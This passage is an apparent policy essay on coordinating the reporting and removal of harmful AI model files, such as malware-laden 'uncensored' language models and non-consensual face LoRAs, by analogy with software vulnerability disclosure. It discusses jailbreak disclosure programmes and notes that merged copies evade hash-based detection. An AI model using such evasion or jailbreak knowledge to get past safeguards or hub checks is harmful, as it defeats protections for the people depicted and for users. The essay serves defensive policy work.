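Malware is also easier to detect. A scanner can find extra bytes after the weights without running the model, and an analyst can examine what they do. A LoRA file doesn't record whether the woman it depicts consented. Malware scan results can also be ambiguous, since legitimate models can contain code that runs when they load, but an analyst can usually resolve the ambiguity by reading the code.

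Hugging Face disabled all five of Düzgün's language models, which were advertised as "uncensored", after he exposed their hidden commands. It still hosts thousands of models that lack safeguards but carry no malware. In early October it removed one whose title advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that similar models remained, including others from the same uploader, and the company did not respond when asked why. Its policy bans models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but people disagree about whether removing a model's safeguards is evidence that it was designed for those purposes.

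### One adapter on several hubs

An invented example shows how far the software model could work for a harmful adapter. A teacher hears from a former pupil that someone is sharing a LoRA of her. It is on Hugging Face as "Test model", there is an exact copy on Civitai, and somebody has merged it into a checkpoint on a third hub. Suppose there is a coordination centre for model hubs.

The teacher sends the centre the address on Hugging Face and some photographs of herself. The centre opens a case, gives it a number and computes the file's hash.

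An analyst then loads the LoRA into an ordinary checkpoint and generates 20 portraits of a clothed woman. A face-recognition program matches 18 of them to the teacher. The same prompts produce no matches without the LoRA. The analyst has shown that the LoRA copies her face, and how reliably, without making a sexual image of her.

This is enough for Civitai, which bans all models of real people. Hugging Face's rules concern sexual content and privacy, so the analyst looks for signs of the LoRA's purpose and finds sexual terms in the training captions stored in the file. If the LoRA had seemed to depict a child, the analyst would have had to stop before generating anything and contact a hotline.

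The centre sends its findings and the hash to every hub at once. Hugging Face and Civitai find exact copies within minutes and delete them. The third hub finds nothing because merging has changed the hash. A month later, the centre compares weights on the third hub and finds the merged checkpoint. It also looks up the hash in the index that volunteers built for deleted Civitai models and finds a new copy on Hugging Face under another account.

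Finally, the centre publishes a record of the case. A CVE entry names the faulty product so users can protect themselves, but publishing the LoRA's name or hash would help people find it. The public record therefore gives only the number of copies, the hubs, the dates and what each hub did.

No institution appears to have the duty to take a case through all these steps, and there are some that nobody has the power to carry out.

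| Step | Who can do it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Anyone, to each hub separately | A body that must accept one report for all hubs |
| Case number | Each hub, for its own cases | A body that can issue a number all hubs recognise |
| Checking a LoRA of an adult | Hubs and researchers, using clothed portraits | A duty on any outside body to check |
| Checking a LoRA for CSAM | Hotlines, from existing images | A publicly named tester with authority to run the model |
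| Notice to other hubs | Anyone who knows about the copies | A duty on the first hub to warn the others |
| Removal | Each hub, on its own site | A body with power over all hubs |
| Later check for copies | Anyone, on public pages; hubs, in private files | A duty to look again |
| Public record | Larger platforms in the EU, for their own decisions | A duty to combine records about the same file |

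A European trusted flagger could voluntarily do much of this work, though it couldn't order a removal. CERT/CC has the experience, but its staff specialise in security flaws rather than harms involving people's faces. Governments are also trying to coordinate the reporting of software flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts think the US government has overblown the promise of its new programme, Gold Eagle, although the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

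### Nobody to fix it, and no way to patch it

A software company usually wants to fix its product, but the person who uploaded the teacher's LoRA intended it to work as it does, so CERT/CC can't ask him for a patch.

But the people who upload malware don't want to fix it either. The system works anyway because Hugging Face takes the place of the vendor. Hugging Face can't repair the LoRA, but it can delete it, block its hash and improve the software that failed to catch it. This works only if Hugging Face is willing to act, and it is more willing when the victims are its own users. Software coordinators also deal with unwilling companies. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* covers vendors nobody can reach and vendors with a history of treating people who report vulnerabilities poorly.

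Rewards would need a different design. If a hub paid for each harmful LoRA reported, somebody could train one in 15 minutes, upload it from a second account and collect the money. Huntr avoids this problem by asking for new attack methods rather than individual bad files. A hub could similarly pay researchers who show how banned LoRAs get past its checks.

The objection about downloaded weights is harder to answer. When a company publishes a software fix, most users want to install it. People who downloaded Düzgün's five models also have a reason to act on his article. He released a free tool that finds the hidden code and can rebuild a clean file. Someone who downloaded the teacher's LoRA to make nudes of her has no such reason and would ignore a request to delete it.

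Publishing the details therefore does less good for a LoRA than for a software bug, and it can do more harm. Transluce makes an exception for such cases and may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially about open models that nobody can patch.

### Deadlines against delay

Private reporting can also help a company keep a problem quiet. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes this danger for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's programme bars them from discussing even resolved problems without the company's consent. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed evidence of a serious jailbreak to Elon Musk's AI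 company and received only an automatic reply.

Software researchers counter such delays by setting a publication deadline before they know how the company will respond. Longpre and colleagues cite research which found that disclosure by outsiders made companies release fixes much faster. That evidence is about software vendors, whose customers are at risk until the fix arrives, so the effect on model hubs could be weaker.

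Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter. Anthropic, whose models find flaws in other organisations' software, has given those organisations 90 days. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic will also aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30. It argues that a long wait no longer keeps a flaw secret, because if one AI model can find it, another probably will too.

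Anthropic allows only seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. A harmful LoRA on a public hub is closest to this case, since people can download and use it from the first day. The five malicious language models had about 400 downloads a day before Düzgün's article. At that rate, they would have gained another 2,800 downloads in seven days and 18,000 in 45.

A seven-day limit is reasonable for one LoRA but could overwhelm a hub that receives thousands of reports at once. Reviewing the 5,000 copied models that 404 Media found would take about 830 hours at ten minutes each, or a week's work for 21 people. If a coordination centre had already checked them, the hub could disable them all, let uploaders appeal, and review a random 5%, which would take about 42 hours, or a week's work for one person.

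Poor reports can also take up the time hubs have to respond. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its rewards scheme into a public and a private one. A short deadline would be fairer to hubs if a centre filtered out weak reports.

When the deadline passes, the centre should publish the hub's name, the number of files it reported and the number still online, but nothing that helps people find them. Hugging Face has reasons to care about such a notice because it has business customers and a pending sale. An archive created to preserve files that other hubs delete might treat it as an advertisement.
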